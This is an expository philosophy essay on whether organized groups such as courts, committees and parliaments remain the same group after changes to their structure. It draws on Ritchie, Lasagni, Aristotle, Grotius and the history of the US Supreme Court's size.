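# Whether a group survives changes to its own organizational structure

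## What a change of structure is, and the cases that make it a puzzle

Whether a group survives a change to its own organizational structure is a question in social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies what groups, institutions and other social things are. Legislatures add seats to courts, committees rewrite their voting rules, and companies merge departments. Each of these changes may alter a group that continues to exist, or it may end that group and begin another under the same name. In everyday speech, people nearly always assume that the group has survived. Philosophers disagree about whether that assumption is right and about what would make it right.

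The question arises for organized groups, such as courts, committees and teams, whose members fill roles defined by their relations to one another. People born in 1980 also form a group in a loose sense, but only because they share a feature, so the group has no organization to change. Katherine Ritchie's *What are groups?* gives an influential account of organized groups. It describes a structure as a network of positions, called nodes, connected by relations that fix what the occupant of each node is there to do. The structure is abstract, and different sets of people could fill it. A group exists when people occupy the nodes, and Ritchie calls the group a realization of the structure.

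### A committee drawn as a graph

Suppose a foundation sets up a committee to award a yearly prize. The committee has three nodes: a chair, a secretary and a judge. The chair calls the other two to meetings, so an arrow marked "convenes" runs from the chair to each of them. The secretary answers to the chair for the minutes, so another arrow runs from the secretary to the chair. A candidate wins when at least two of the three vote for her. This voting rule relates all three nodes, so an arrow between two of them can't represent it. The structure is the pair (N, R), where N is the set of nodes and R is the set of relations, including the voting rule. A separate list, the assignment, pairs each node with a person: Ana is chair, Ben is secretary and Carla is judge.

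When Ben retires and Dan takes over the minutes, only the assignment changes. This is a replacement, like Amy Coney Barrett succeeding Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the US Supreme Court. A restructuring is a change in N or R. The committee restructures if it adds a treasurer, lets the judge convene meetings, or raises the number of votes a winner needs. Some of these changes require nobody to join or leave.

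The distinction between a change of structure and a change of membership is less clear when a group grows. David Strohmaier's *There Are no Empty Groups* (2019) describes a reading group of Rory, Paris and Doyle. Marty later joins, and Paris then makes herself leader. Paris's promotion plainly changes a relation, but Marty's arrival is harder to classify. A reading group usually has no fixed number of places, and Strohmaier's notation keeps the relation among the members the same while the list of members gets longer. By contrast, a tenth justice cannot join a court of nine until a legislature creates a tenth seat. Growth therefore requires a change of structure when the structure fixes the number of nodes, and otherwise changes only the membership.

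### One group, or two that are alike

To persist is to be numerically the same thing at different times, however much the thing's qualities change. Persistence is different from similarity. Two new coins from the same mint look alike but are still two coins, while a woman of sixty is very unlike the child she was at six but is still the same person. Groups, too, can be alike without being the same group. Giulia Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, remarks that graduation committees at Italian universities plausibly all rest on the same bylaws. A committee in Turin and a committee in Bari may then have matching structures, but nobody would count them as one committee. In a restructuring, the structures before and after do not match, but the group may still be the same one.

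A definition of what a group is at a given moment does not settle whether the group survives a change of structure. Ritchie has also proposed a criterion of identity, which Brian Epstein criticizes in *What are social groups?* (2017). On this criterion, groups G1 and G2 are identical if and only if, at every time and in every possible world, they have the same structure and the same people in the same nodes. The criterion compares G1 with G2 at each time, but does not compare a group's structure at one time with its structure at another. Epstein points out that it therefore allows a single group to have a radically different structure at every moment of its existence, which he finds bizarre. He argues that if structure matters to what a group is, the theory needs some limit on how structure may change.

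### Types of restructuring

Lasagni counts any change in the pattern of interaction among the nodes as a structural change. On a definition that broad, restructurings fall into five types:

- The number of nodes changes. A legislature adds seats to a court, or a family has a second child.
- The relations between nodes change. A committee gives up majority voting for unanimity, or a team of equals acquires a leader.
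- The roles or powers that go with the nodes change. A company takes hiring away from its department heads and gives it to a personnel office that already exists.
- The function of the whole group changes. During the pandemic, in one of Lasagni's examples, major fashion houses turned part of their plants over to surgical gowns and masks.
- The kind of body changes. A reading group incorporates as a publishing company.

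Counting a group's function or kind as part of its structure stretches the idea of structure furthest. Lasagni includes function because she takes the network of relations to incorporate what the group as a whole is for. Epstein's remarks on function give some reason to doubt this. He observes that many structured groups have several competing functions, and that some have lost the function they once had while the organization continues. A group's structure can therefore at least outlast its function.

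A change of kind raises a further difficulty. Epstein holds that criteria of identity belong to kinds, so the rule for when board of directors x and board of directors y are the same board may differ from the rule for sports teams. The publishing company used to be a reading group, and neither the rule for reading groups nor the rule for companies obviously covers it both before and after the change.

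### The Supreme Court of the United States

Strohmaier calls the US Supreme Court a prime example in the philosophy of groups, and its history includes several of these types of change. Congress sets the number of justices by ordinary statute. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, lists the act that organized the Court and the seven later acts that changed its authorized size.

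| Date of act | Authorized justices | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| September 24, 1789 | 6 | Congress provided for a chief justice and five associates |
| February 13, 1801 | 5 | The cut was to wait for the next vacancy, and none occurred |
| March 8, 1802 | 6 | Congress repealed the cut |
| February 24, 1807 | 7 | Congress added one seat |
| March 3, 1837 | 9 | Congress added two seats |
| March 3, 1863 | 10 | Congress added one seat |
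| July 23, 1866 | 7 | Seats were to lapse as they fell vacant; the bench shrank only to eight |
| April 10, 1869 | 9 | Congress set the present size |

The two cuts show that the number of nodes can differ from the number of people occupying them. Between 1866 and 1869 the statute authorized seven justices, yet at least eight were always in office, so the number of nodes in those years depends on whether one counts the seats in the statute or the justices on the bench. An ordinary vacancy raises a related problem. On Ritchie's account, a structure is realized only when people occupy every node. A nine-seat court with eight justices would then, strictly, not realize its structure, and the Court would go out of existence whenever a justice died. A defender of the account could reply that the structure requires only enough justices to hear cases. The act of 1869 included such a rule, making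 six justices a quorum, according to the National Constitution Center's *Why does the Supreme Court have nine justices*.

According to the Library of Congress' *The Size of the United States Supreme Court* (2020), Congress added seats to the Court along with new judicial circuits: one seat in 1807 with a circuit for Kentucky, Ohio and Tennessee, two in 1837 with two more circuits, and one in 1863 with a tenth. Each new seat was also a post in a particular region, because a justice then sat with a local district judge on a circuit court and presided at trials, including Aaron Burr's trial for treason. In 1891 Congress changed the justices' job without changing the number of seats, by giving the circuit courts' appellate work to new courts of appeals so that justices no longer had to ride circuit.

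The act of February 13, 1925, known as the Judges' Bill, went further. It repealed much of the Court's mandatory jurisdiction, which had obliged it to hear many kinds of appeal. Most cases could now reach the Court only if the justices granted a writ of certiorari, an order that calls up a case from a lower court for review. A few appeals as of right remained, such as when a federal court of appeals had struck down a state statute on constitutional grounds. The Federal Judicial Center's *Landmark Legislation* treats the act as a fundamental redefinition of the Court's role, under which the Court became primarily a forum for constitutional questions and the courts of appeals made the final decision in most other federal cases. Hardiman (2026) describes the jurisdiction that Congress gives the Court as now almost completely discretionary. Four justices must vote to take a case, and the Court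 takes so few that the judgments of the courts of appeals are final more than 99 percent of the time.

A drawing of the Court's nine seats would look the same in 1924 and in 1926. But the justices' powers changed, and so did the Court's relations to the courts below it, for the Court is itself a node in a larger structure, the federal judiciary. The number of seats is therefore a poor measure of how deep a restructuring goes.

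Congress may change the number of justices again. The latest bill to enlarge the Court is H.R. 8647, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Representative Green's Original Legislation* (2026), which Al Green, a Texas Democrat, introduced on May 4, 2026. It would raise the number of associate justices from eight to twelve, for a Court of thirteen, and the quorum from six to eight. The bill would therefore change a relation as well as the number of nodes, and a majority of the full bench would rise from five votes to seven. The Court would grow by a larger proportion than under any earlier act. As of September 5, *Legislation to Expand the Supreme Court*, a record of such bills kept by the campaign Supreme 13, listed no other for the 2025–2026 Congress and showed this one before the House Judiciary Committee.

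Republicans tried to rule out the possibility with a constitutional amendment to fix the Court at nine. On September 2, 2026, the House voted 212 to 206 in favor, far short of the required two-thirds, as CBS News reported in *House rejects GOP constitutional amendment to limit Supreme Court to 9 justices*. Patrick McNeil (2026), in *House fails to pass "partisan power grab by MAGA"*, reports that Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, asked during the debate whether the Court could still sit and vote with one seat empty if the Constitution required nine justices. Raskin meant this as a complaint about loose drafting, but the answer depends on whether "nine justices" refers to nodes or to the people in them. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and CBS News, in *Democrats could dust off plans for Supreme Court reforms*, reported that they might now pursue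 changes to the Court.

### A smaller parliament and a stricter vote

Italy changed its legislature in the other direction, cutting the number of elected members of Parliament from 945 to 600 after a referendum on September 20 and 21, 2020. Lasagni traces the legal basis to Constitutional Law No. 1 of October 19, 2020, which amended articles 56, 57 and 59 of the constitution. The cut removed more than a third of the seats, a larger proportion than in any of the changes to the American court. Congress can resize the Supreme Court through an ordinary act, whereas Italy had to amend its constitution to resize Parliament. The theories disagree about whether the source of a change, and the permission for it, affect a group's persistence.

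A committee that moves from majority voting to unanimity does not change in size. Lasagni uses the case of a committee that picks the winner of a competition, like the prize committee above. Ana, Ben and Carla keep their nodes, but their votes now combine differently. Under majority rule, four combinations of supporters can make a candidate win (any of the three pairs, or all three members), but under unanimity only all three together can. Each member therefore gains a veto. On a committee of nine, the number of winning combinations would drop from 256 to one. An outsider watching the members meet might notice no change, but the same opinions could now lead to different decisions.

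### What hangs on the answer

Philosophers commonly treat organized groups as agents that can make decisions and act on them. Lasagni infers from this that knowing whether a group is numerically the same before and after a change helps determine whether the present group is responsible for what a past group did.

Suppose that the prize committee, while it still voted by majority, promised a winner her money in two installments, ruled that nobody may win twice, and passed over a candidate because of her religion. It then starts requiring unanimity. If it is still the same committee, it owes the second installment, its ruling binds it until it votes otherwise, and the candidate may blame it for passing her over. If a new committee has replaced it, the debt, the ruling and the wrong all belong to a body that no longer exists. The same applies to the judgments of a Supreme Court with ten members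 and the laws of an Italian Parliament with 945.

A statute or a contract can reduce the practical effect by passing debts and rulings on to a successor, but blame is harder to transfer. An heir may have to pay what a dead swindler owed, even though the heir did not commit the fraud. Similarly, a new committee that apologized to the rejected candidate would be apologizing for what a different committee did.

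## The view that a group must keep its structure

Unpaid debts also prompted one of the earliest discussions of the question. In Aristotle's *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, a city has changed from a tyranny or an oligarchy to a democracy, and some people refuse to honor contracts from before the change. They argue that the tyrant, not the city, made those contracts, and that the old constitution rested on force and did not serve the common good. Aristotle replies that if a democracy also rests on force, its acts are no more the city's own than a tyrant's are. The dispute leads him to ask more generally what makes a city the same city or a different one.

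Aristotle thinks it superficial to judge whether a city is the same by looking only at its place and inhabitants. A city is a partnership of citizens in a constitution, by which he means the arrangement of the city's offices, above all the highest. He concludes that when the constitution changes in form, the city is no longer the same, even if the same families live on the same land. Whether it keeps its name makes no difference. He compares the city to a chorus, since a comic chorus and a tragic one are different choruses even when they have the same performers. Likewise, the same notes make one scale in the Dorian mode and another in the Phrygian.

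Aristotle says that whether the new city ought to pay the old city's debts is "quite another question," and he leaves it open. This makes his view easier to accept, because someone can hold that a revolution founds a new city and also that the new city must pay. *Responding to historical injustices* (2022) also weakens the link between identity and what matters in a group's survival. It argues that when a group divides in two, each half may have all the relations to the original that ordinarily constitute survival, although the original cannot be numerically identical to both.

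The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius took the opposite view of revolutions in 1625, in a chapter of his treatise on the law of war and peace titled *In What Cases Jurisdiction and Property Cease*. He held that the Roman people remained the same under kings, consuls and emperors. A republic that becomes a kingdom therefore still owes what it borrowed as a republic, because the people keeps its rights and powers and now exercises them through a king. Grotius answered Aristotle's musical comparison by pointing out that an artificial body can have several forms at once. An army contains many subordinate commands but takes the field as one, which suggests that a general could rearrange the commands without raising a new army.

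Yet Grotius thought that a people needed some form. He cites Capua, where the Romans let people stay but took away the town's senate, public council and magistrates, so that only a multitude of inhabitants remained. Aristotle and Grotius therefore agree that a political body must keep its form, but Aristotle takes that form to be the arrangement of the highest offices, while Grotius takes it to be the people's possession of certain rights in common, above all sovereignty.

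### A condition for organized groups in general

Katherine Ritchie's 2013 account of groups as realizations of structures extends Aristotle's thought about cities to courts, teams and committees. The philosopher Kit Fine quotes its central claim in *The Identity of Social Groups* (2020): "The persistence of G requires the continuity of the realization of S." Here G is a group and S is the structure that its members realized when the group came into existence. For G to persist, its members must continue to stand in the relations that S requires. Ritchie has since allowed that groups can survive changes of structure.

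Paul Sheehy proposed a similar condition in 2006, which Lasagni quotes. He held that a group survives only if its parts "continue to be organized in the relevant object-making fashion," even if new parts replace old ones over time. Philosophers call this general approach structuralism.

Suppose the foundation set up the prize committee in January. On the strict view, the committee still exists in December only if three people have occupied its three nodes and stood in the original relations at every moment since.

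This one condition fits much of what people ordinarily believe about groups. When an editor retires from a philosophy journal's board and a colleague takes over the position, hardly anyone thinks the board has ended. A philosopher who identifies the board with its members has to say it has ended, while a structuralist can say it continues because it keeps its organization.

Structuralism can also allow for irreplaceable members. Lasagni discusses the band Florence and the Machine, which fans regarded as the same band after its drummer left in 2018, but probably would not if its singer, Florence Welch, left. In later work Ritchie suggests that a node may, as a limiting case, require one particular person. If only Welch can fill the singer's node, the band's structure would go unrealized without her, even though other drummers can fill the drummer's node.

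The other advantage is that the view can distinguish groups that share all their members. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla also serve as the foundation's building committee, with Carla in the chair and a rule of unanimity. The foundation could abolish the building committee and keep the prize committee, so these must be two committees. If each were nothing more than the three people, they would be the same committee. A structuralist can tell them apart because the three people are related differently in each.

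*Social Groups Are Concrete Material Particulars* (Richardson 2022) offers a non-structuralist explanation of why a chess club and a nature club with the same members seem distinct, while still treating groups as material things.

Even if structuralism explains both facts best, neither fact requires a group to keep its structure. Two committees can be told apart on a given day if they have different structures on that day. If a committee survives whenever its structure stays the same, that explains why Dan can replace Ben, but it leaves open whether the committee also survives when its structure changes.

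Capua gives the view better support. If the foundation abolishes the prize committee but Ana, Ben and Carla still have lunch together, the committee no longer exists, even though all its members do. A committee must therefore have some structure for as long as it exists. But it does not follow that it must always have the same structure, just as a traveler who sleeps in a bed every night need not always sleep in the same one.

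The remaining reasons to accept the strict condition are that it is simple and that it limits structural change. Epstein objected that Ritchie's criterion of identity allows a group to have a radically different structure at every moment. The strict condition rules this out, but it also rules out much smaller changes.

### A new Supreme Court in 1863

Read strictly, the condition implies that the Supreme Court ceased to exist in 1863 and that another court replaced it. Until March 3 of that year, the Court had nine nodes, and five votes made a majority of the full bench. Congress then added a tenth node, which raised that majority to six, so five justices who could once have outvoted their colleagues could now only tie with them. A defender of the strict view can't avoid this implication by saying that the nine-node structure survived as part of the larger one, because the old voting rule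 no longer held among the nine.

By the same reasoning, the statutes setting the Supreme Court's size would have produced six Courts in succession, with six, seven, nine, ten, seven and nine seats, leaving aside the cut of 1801, which never took effect. The Court of 1869 would be a different group from the Court of 1837, although both had nine seats, because the condition requires continuous realization. The Court that denied citizenship to Black Americans in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* in 1857 would have ceased to exist six years later. If the justices' powers count as part of the structure, the Judges' Bill of 1925 would have ended the Court of 1869 as well.

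Lasagni lists more ordinary changes that would also end a group on the strict view. The examples are a company's owners redistributing their shares, a city extending the responsibilities of its police department, and a couple having another child.

A strict structuralist can accept all of this. Aristotle already held that a name may outlast the city that bore it, and a legislature can pass one court's judgments on to the next. It is harder for the structuralist to explain why the nine sitting justices kept their posts in 1863 without anyone appointing them to a new court. If the old court had ceased to exist, it is unclear what posts they were keeping. The structuralist has to say that everyone involved either overlooked the end of an important institution or spoke loosely when they called the larger court the same one.

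### Companies, revolutions and the Inconstants

Fine rejects the requirement using three examples. A company may absorb other companies, shed subdivisions and introduce new departments until its organization is very different. A country may change its whole system of government after a revolution. An imaginary society called the Inconstants has a policy of radically changing its structure every year.

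The company is the most persuasive of the three examples because it is so ordinary. On the strict view, a firm that bought a competitor every year and reorganized around it would become a new firm each time, and its employees would change employers without noticing.

Aristotle would dispute the example of the revolution, because he concluded that such a change produces a different state. But he and Fine may be talking about different things. Aristotle remarks in the same chapter that the word "state" is ambiguous, and Fine treats a country as a whole that includes a territory and a political state. On that view, France could survive a revolution that replaced one French state with another. The example shows at most that countries can outlast their systems of government, which is close to what Grotius held about peoples.

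The Inconstants have a policy of changing their society's structure every year. Fine observes that the society's existence would depend on its structure continually changing, rather than staying the same. That claim is stronger than his argument needs. If the Inconstants let a year go by without a change, one might say only that they had neglected their policy, not that their society had ceased to exist. The argument against the strict view requires only that the same society exists in both its first and second years, despite the change in structure. Someone could insist that the Inconstants are really a series of societies, each lasting a year. But it is hard to attribute a policy of yearly change to a society that lasts only one year, although its individual members could still hold that policy among themselves.

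A defender of the strict view can reply to all three examples that the structure, described abstractly enough, never changed. Fine himself says something like this about families. The number of children may rise, but in a sense the division into parents and children stays the same. The Supreme Court could likewise have had one structure since 1789, consisting of a chief justice and some associate justices who decide by majority. The company's structure might be a board that directs managers, who in turn direct staff.

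Fine thinks there is "no reasonable sense" in which the company or the country keeps its structure. This claim may be too hasty for the company, since the description in terms of a board, managers and staff is not unreasonable. It is more convincing for the Inconstants, who might have a monarch one year, an elected council the next and officers chosen by lot the year after. Only a description such as "people who follow whatever arrangement is in force this year" would fit all three arrangements. On Ritchie's account, a structure fixes what the occupant of each node is there to do. This description does not specify what any of the Inconstants is there to do, so it is doubtful that it describes a structure at all.

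### Nodes with no occupant, or several

Fine also offers a way to make the abstract description precise, though he uses it to represent families, not to defend the strict view. He draws the family of John, Mary and their daughter Sue as a graph with three nodes, for a father, a mother and a child. Labels on the graph show that the father is male, the mother is female, the two are spouses, and the child is the child of both. Fine suggests that even a family with one parent can have the same graph, with a null value at one parent node to show that nobody occupies it. In a family with two fathers, both men occupy the father node.

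The Supreme Court could have a graph of this sort with only two nodes, one for the chief justice and one for the associate justices. The associate node held eight people before the enlargement of 1863 and nine afterward, so the assignment of people to nodes changed but the structure did not. When a chief justice dies, that node could take a null value until a successor arrives, so the structure does not require a full bench at all times.

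But the two-node graph leaves out an important fact, the number of seats the law provides. Imagine two courts that each have a chief justice and seven associates. The law provides nine seats for the first court, so one is vacant, and eight for the second. The president can nominate another justice only to the first court, yet on the two-node graph both courts have the same structure and the same number of people at each node. A structuralist could capture the difference by adding the maximum number of associates to the graph. But then Congress did change the Supreme Court's structure in 1863 after all, because it raised that maximum from eight to nine.

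Null values cause a worse problem if there is no limit on their use, because any group could then turn into any other and still count as keeping its structure. For example, the prize committee's graph has three nodes and a soccer team's has eleven, and the two can be combined into one structure of fourteen nodes. While the committee exists, its three nodes have occupants and the other eleven take null values. If the foundation then abolishes the committee and starts a soccer team, the eleven nodes gain occupants and the three take null values, but the fourteen-node structure stays the same.

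To avoid this result, a structuralist has to restrict which nodes may be empty, and when. Such restrictions might come from the nature of the group rather than the shape of its graph. For example, a family can lack one parent, but Fine holds that a family essentially consists of a parent or parents and their children, so no family could have null values at every node.

### How finely to describe a structure

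These difficulties all come from the problem of grain. A group's structure has many true descriptions, some more detailed than others, and on this view, whether the group survives a reform depends on which description one uses. The table lists four descriptions that were all true of the Supreme Court at the start of 1863, and three changes, each considered separately, the last of which is imaginary.

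| Description of the structure | Congress adds a tenth seat (1863) | Congress ends many appeals as of right (1925) | Congress makes the Court a purely advisory body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine justices, five of whom make a majority, with a duty to hear many kinds of appeal | New group | New group | New group |
| A chief justice and any number of associates who decide by majority, with a duty to hear many kinds of appeal | Same structure | New group | New group |
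| A chief justice and associates who give final judgment in cases by majority | Same structure | Same structure | New group |
| People who reach joint decisions by vote | Same structure | Same structure | Same structure |

The descriptions of structure get vaguer further down the table. Whatever fits a detailed description also fits a vaguer one, so a group can keep its structure through at least as many changes in each row as in the row above. On the strict view at the top, a group would not survive reforms that legislatures and companies carry out all the time. Almost any change is compatible with the view at the bottom, where a court could become the board of a swimming club and keep its structure as long as its members went on voting.

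Descriptions with a middle level of detail give more sensible results, but the strict condition provides no reason to prefer them. It requires the structure to stay the same without specifying how much detail belongs to the structure. Sheehy's formula has the same gap. It refers to the "relevant" fashion of organization, and Lasagni points out that this leaves open how flexible that fashion is and which changes it allows.

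The disagreement between Aristotle and Grotius about changes of government is an early instance of the problem. Aristotle describes a city's structure by the arrangement of its highest offices, and by that description Rome became a new body when emperors replaced consuls. Grotius, who uses Rome as an example, describes the structure by the people's possession of sovereignty, so he concludes that the old body continued. Each chose a level of description that suited his subject, since Aristotle was classifying constitutions and Grotius wanted to know what becomes of a nation's rights and debts.

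A structuralist could use the kind of group, its legal basis or its members' practices to determine the right level. Any of these might give a good answer, but then the group's survival would depend partly on something besides its structure, and structuralism would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

### What people count as one group

Ordinary judgment might also favor one level of description over another, and psychologists have begun to study it. *Same people, different group* (Noyes, Keil, Ritchie and colleagues 2023) reports six studies of how people think about organized groups. In four of them, participants counted groups with the same members as numerically distinct when the groups had different structures, even if they had the same function. For instance, the same people playing chess together on Monday and on Tuesday could be two groups if they were organized differently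 on the two days.

One of these four studies compared clubs with tables. Participants told tables apart by how their parts were arranged, even when the tables had the same parts and were easy to take apart and reassemble. In another study, participants rated groups as existing in space and time, as concrete objects do. Noyes and colleagues conclude that people think of a group as having at least two components, its members and its structure. In the last study, participants judged one person exemplary with respect to one group and condemnable with respect to another, even though the two groups had the same members.

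These findings are good evidence that structure affects how people count groups, and against any theory on which people simply equate a group with its members. They give much less support to the strict view, because telling two groups apart is different from judging whether one group survives a reform. Monday's chess players and Tuesday's, like Aristotle's comic and tragic choruses, are two groups with the same members, and neither group has turned into the other. A more direct test would describe a single club that votes to change its rules, and ask participants whether the club that meets the following week still has to pay a prize promised before the vote.

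The comparison with tables is a little better, since the same parts can form first one table and then another. But taking a table apart to build a different one resembles disbanding a club and founding a new one with the same people. Adding a seat to a court is more like pulling out a table's leaf, which few people would describe as replacing the table.

David Rose studied survival directly in *Persistence through Function Preservation* (2015), but in material objects rather than groups. He found that people tend to judge that an object survives alterations when it keeps its function. If people think about groups the same way, they should say that the Supreme Court survived its enlargement in 1863, because it continued to give final judgment in cases.

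Function can matter as much as it does in Rose's results even though the participants of Noyes and colleagues could count two groups with the same function. Keeping its function may help a thing to last, but sharing a function does not make two things one. For example, a kettle with a new handle and a new lid may be the same kettle because it still boils water, but a second kettle that boils water is a different kettle.

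Rose concludes that metaphysicians should dismiss these judgments because they rest on a mistaken view of nature as full of purposes. That criticism has less force for courts and committees, since their founders did set them up for a purpose. A structuralist might therefore solve the problem of grain by counting as structure only the relations a group needs to perform its function. On this view, the Court would have kept its structure in 1863 but would lose it if Congress made it an advisory body.

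This proposal works best for groups with a single settled purpose, but Epstein observed that many groups don't have one. During the pandemic, some fashion houses switched factories to making surgical gowns. The new work required different relations among their staff, but their customers did not think they were dealing with different companies.

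## The view that a group can restructure within limits its charter and practices set

A group's legal basis may also show which changes it can survive, even if the group has several purposes or none. Charters and bylaws often contain rules about how much an organization may vary. Lasagni bases a theory of persistence on such rules and similar unwritten ones, starting from a question Katherine Ritchie left open.

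In *Social Structures and the Ontology of Social Groups*, Ritchie (2020) allows that groups can survive changes of structure as well as changes of membership. Ritchie does not explain which changes of structure a group can survive, but suggests that its causal origin plausibly matters. The intentions of its members, and of outsiders with authority over it, may matter too, and the conditions for survival may differ widely between types of group.

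Ritchie's earlier survey article, *The Metaphysics of Social Groups* (2015), gives the example of a baseball team, which would not persist if its organization came to include only a president, a vice president and a treasurer. Few people would disagree, but the example is too extreme to give much guidance about ordinary reforms.

### How a structure depends on social facts

The 2020 paper does explain what makes a structure social, and Lasagni uses that explanation to fill the gap. A structure is social if it depends constitutively on social factors, such as practices, agreements, beliefs and laws. This differs from causal dependence. Mason and Ritchie, in *Social Ontology*, give the example of a compound that chemists synthesize in a laboratory. Social practices help cause the compound to exist, but a chemist can define it without mentioning them. A university may depend on social factors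 in both ways.

On Ritchie's definition, a structure S constitutively depends on social factors if at least one of these conditions holds:

- A definition of what it is to be S must refer to social factors.
- Social factors are metaphysically necessary for S to exist.
- Social factors ground the existence of S, or the fact that S exists.

The grounds of a fact are whatever makes it hold. Mason and Ritchie join the conditions with "or" to avoid taking a stand on how best to describe the dependence. Lasagni uses the condition about grounds. Some grounds are internal to a group, like an agreement among the musicians in a band, and others are external, like the band's record contract.

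Ritchie's condition concerns why a structure exists, but a theory of persistence needs to explain why a particular group has that structure. If structures are abstract, the pattern of three people deciding by majority may exist whatever the foundation writes in the prize committee's charter. The charter explains why Ana, Ben and Carla follow that pattern, and an explanation of this kind could limit how their committee may change.

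### Working out the margins

The first step in Lasagni's test is to identify the grounds of the group's structure. The second is to work out the range of structures those grounds allow, which she calls the group's flexibility margins. The group survives a change if its new structure lies within these margins; otherwise, a different group has taken its place.

Lasagni applies the test to her example of a committee that switches from majority voting to unanimity. In the first case, the committee's charter forbids unanimity and gives the members no power to change the rules. Even if all the members want the switch and start voting that way, the committee that decides by unanimity is numerically different from the one that decided by majority. She adds that the change would probably incur sanctions.

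If the charter instead allows either rule, the committee survives the switch. It also survives if the charter lets the members choose the rule, even without listing options. Ana, Ben and Carla could then decide that a candidate needs only one vote to win and still be the same committee.

In her next case, the committee's members elect a spokesperson, a role that nobody foresaw and the charter doesn't mention. Lasagni holds that the committee survives as long as none of its grounds rules out the new role. The margins therefore include any change the grounds don't rule out, even if they don't expressly permit it. This makes the theory much more plausible, because founders can't foresee every useful change to a group.

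A group's grounds may also conflict. Suppose its charter sets the voting rule, while an outside authority controls appointments. Electing a spokesperson may be compatible with the charter but contradict the authority's power to appoint. Lasagni thinks groups presumably do not survive unexpected changes that contradict their grounds.

If conflict with any one ground is enough to end the group, the margins include only structures that every ground allows. For example, the prize committee's charter might allow it to require either two or three votes for a winner, while an agreement with the donor allows either one or two. Only the two-vote rule satisfies both documents, so the committee could not change that rule and survive, even though each document alone would allow a change.

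On this view, each additional charter rule or practice can narrow the range of structural changes a group can survive, but never widen it. This has the odd consequence that reorganization can destroy a heavily regulated bank more easily than an informal club. Some philosophers also object that a group can break its charter and remain the same group. It is hard to believe, for example, that a committee stops existing because its members chose a spokesperson without permission.

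### The Supreme Court and the Italian Parliament

The US Constitution provides for one Supreme Court but leaves the number of justices to Congress. It permits a Court of six, seven, nine or ten seats, so by Lasagni's test there has been a single Court since 1789, rather than the six that the strict view implies. In an interview for the philosophy podcast Elucidations (*transcript episode 115*), Ritchie also describes the Court as one group that has existed since 1789.

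The test also helps determine how much detail a description of a group's structure should include. The Constitution lets Congress make exceptions to the Supreme Court's appellate jurisdiction, so the Court survived the Judges' Bill of 1925. But the Constitution also gives the Court judicial power, so an act that made it a purely advisory body would exceed the limits on restructuring. The Constitution therefore provides a reason, which the strict view lacked, to describe the Court simply as a chief justice and associates who give final judgment in cases by majority.

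However, the Court's structure is also grounded in statute. At the start of 1863, the Court had nine seats partly because of the act of 1837, and a tenth seat contradicted that act. By the rule for conflicting grounds, the enlargement would have ended the Court. It seems right to reply that the Constitution outranks the statute and lets Congress amend it, but this adds a ranking of grounds that is not in Lasagni's committee cases.

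On this view, the failed constitutional amendment to fix the Court at nine seats would have kept the Court's size the same but narrowed the limits within which it could restructure. If the amendment had been ratified and a later Congress had added four seats by ordinary statute, with the justices going along, the result would have been a new Court, whereas without the amendment the same statute would only have enlarged the old one.

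Lasagni concludes that the Italian Parliament survived the cut in its seats because both the cut and the procedure were compatible with the constitution. But the law that made the cut amended the constitution. The old text required 630 deputies and 315 senators, 945 members in all, and the new text requires 600, so neither version allows both structures. The Parliament can therefore pass this test of compatibility only if a group can survive a change in its own grounds.

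### Unwritten grounds

One has to know what a group's structure is grounded in before asking what happens when those grounds change. Lasagni calls finding these grounds the identification problem and leaves it open. Charters and contracts are easy to find, but a structure may also rest on unwritten habits and beliefs. For instance, a band's structure may depend partly on its record contract and partly on the intentions, emotions and behavior of the fans who buy its music.

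She suggests looking for what Brian Epstein calls anchors, the facts that make some social facts the grounds of others. Suppose that, by convention, charters and statutes determine how committees are organized. This convention is an anchor that explains why the prize committee's charter is a ground of its organization, while Ben's private wish for a veto is not. A legal convention could likewise explain why the Constitution outranks a statute.

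Appealing to anchors helps less when the convention itself is unclear. Lawyers broadly agree about what gives a statute its force, but there is no such agreement about whether fans help determine how a band is organized. Epstein also allows different things to anchor social facts of the same type, so what settles the matter for one band may not settle it for another.

Lasagni accepts that philosophers will have to investigate groups case by case. For a graduation committee at an Italian university, they might start with the national bylaws and then look for any internal regulations the university has added. The theory therefore provides a method for finding a group's persistence conditions rather than one list for all groups.

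### When the grounds change

Lasagni's other open question, the transformation problem, is what happens to a group when its grounds change. She sketches a reply that applies the same test to the anchors, which are whatever makes those grounds the group's grounds. The group persists if the change is consistent with its anchors, and otherwise it does not. For example, if a company's statute has its authority because all the members agreed to it, they can amend the statute by unanimous decision and the company will survive.

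On this reply, the Italian Parliament survived the cut, because the cut followed Article 138 of the constitution, which sets out how Parliament may amend the constitution and when voters may demand a referendum. The reply also covers changes from outside a group. Hanschmann (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Organized Social Groups*, observes that if groups had to keep their structures, the Chicago White Sox would not have survived 1973. In that year baseball's American League adopted the designated hitter, a player who bats in place of the pitcher. On Lasagni's reply, the team survived if the league made this change in the way that gives its rules authority over teams.

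But the reply sets very loose limits when someone can amend a group's charter without restriction. Suppose the foundation's board may rewrite the prize committee's charter however it likes. It first tells the committee to choose winners by lot, then replaces the prize with the care of the garden, and finally turns the committee into a soccer team. Every amendment follows the rules, so the reply implies that the soccer team is the same group as the committee. The reply would then allow changes as radical as those Epstein found bizarre.

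Some constitutions restrict what can be amended. Article 139 of the Italian constitution, for example, protects the republican form of government from amendment. But a charter need not contain such a restriction. Lasagni could reply that the convention behind committee charters covers only committees, so it cannot support a charter for a soccer team. That reply would restore a limit, but the limit would come from the kind of group rather than from the charter.

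The anchors can change as well. Suppose the company's members unanimously agree that two-thirds of them may amend the statute in future. To tell whether the company survives that change, one would have to ask what made unanimity decisive, and whether it allowed the members to give unanimity up. The same question can then arise about whatever made unanimity decisive.

For a state, the questions eventually lead to the practices of the judges, officials and citizens who treat the constitution as law. No further rule determines how those practices may change. If a group may make any change that its charter and practices don't rule out, as in the case of the spokesperson, then any change in those practices is acceptable, including a revolution. If a change must be authorized, no change in them is acceptable.

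Lasagni's proposal therefore moves the question up a level, but this is often progress because most reforms leave the higher levels unchanged. When Congress added a seat to the Supreme Court in 1863, it relied on the Constitution without altering it, so the Constitution could serve as a fixed standard. The proposal is least useful for revolutions, which are the changes Aristotle and Grotius disagreed about.

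### A permitted structure and the same group

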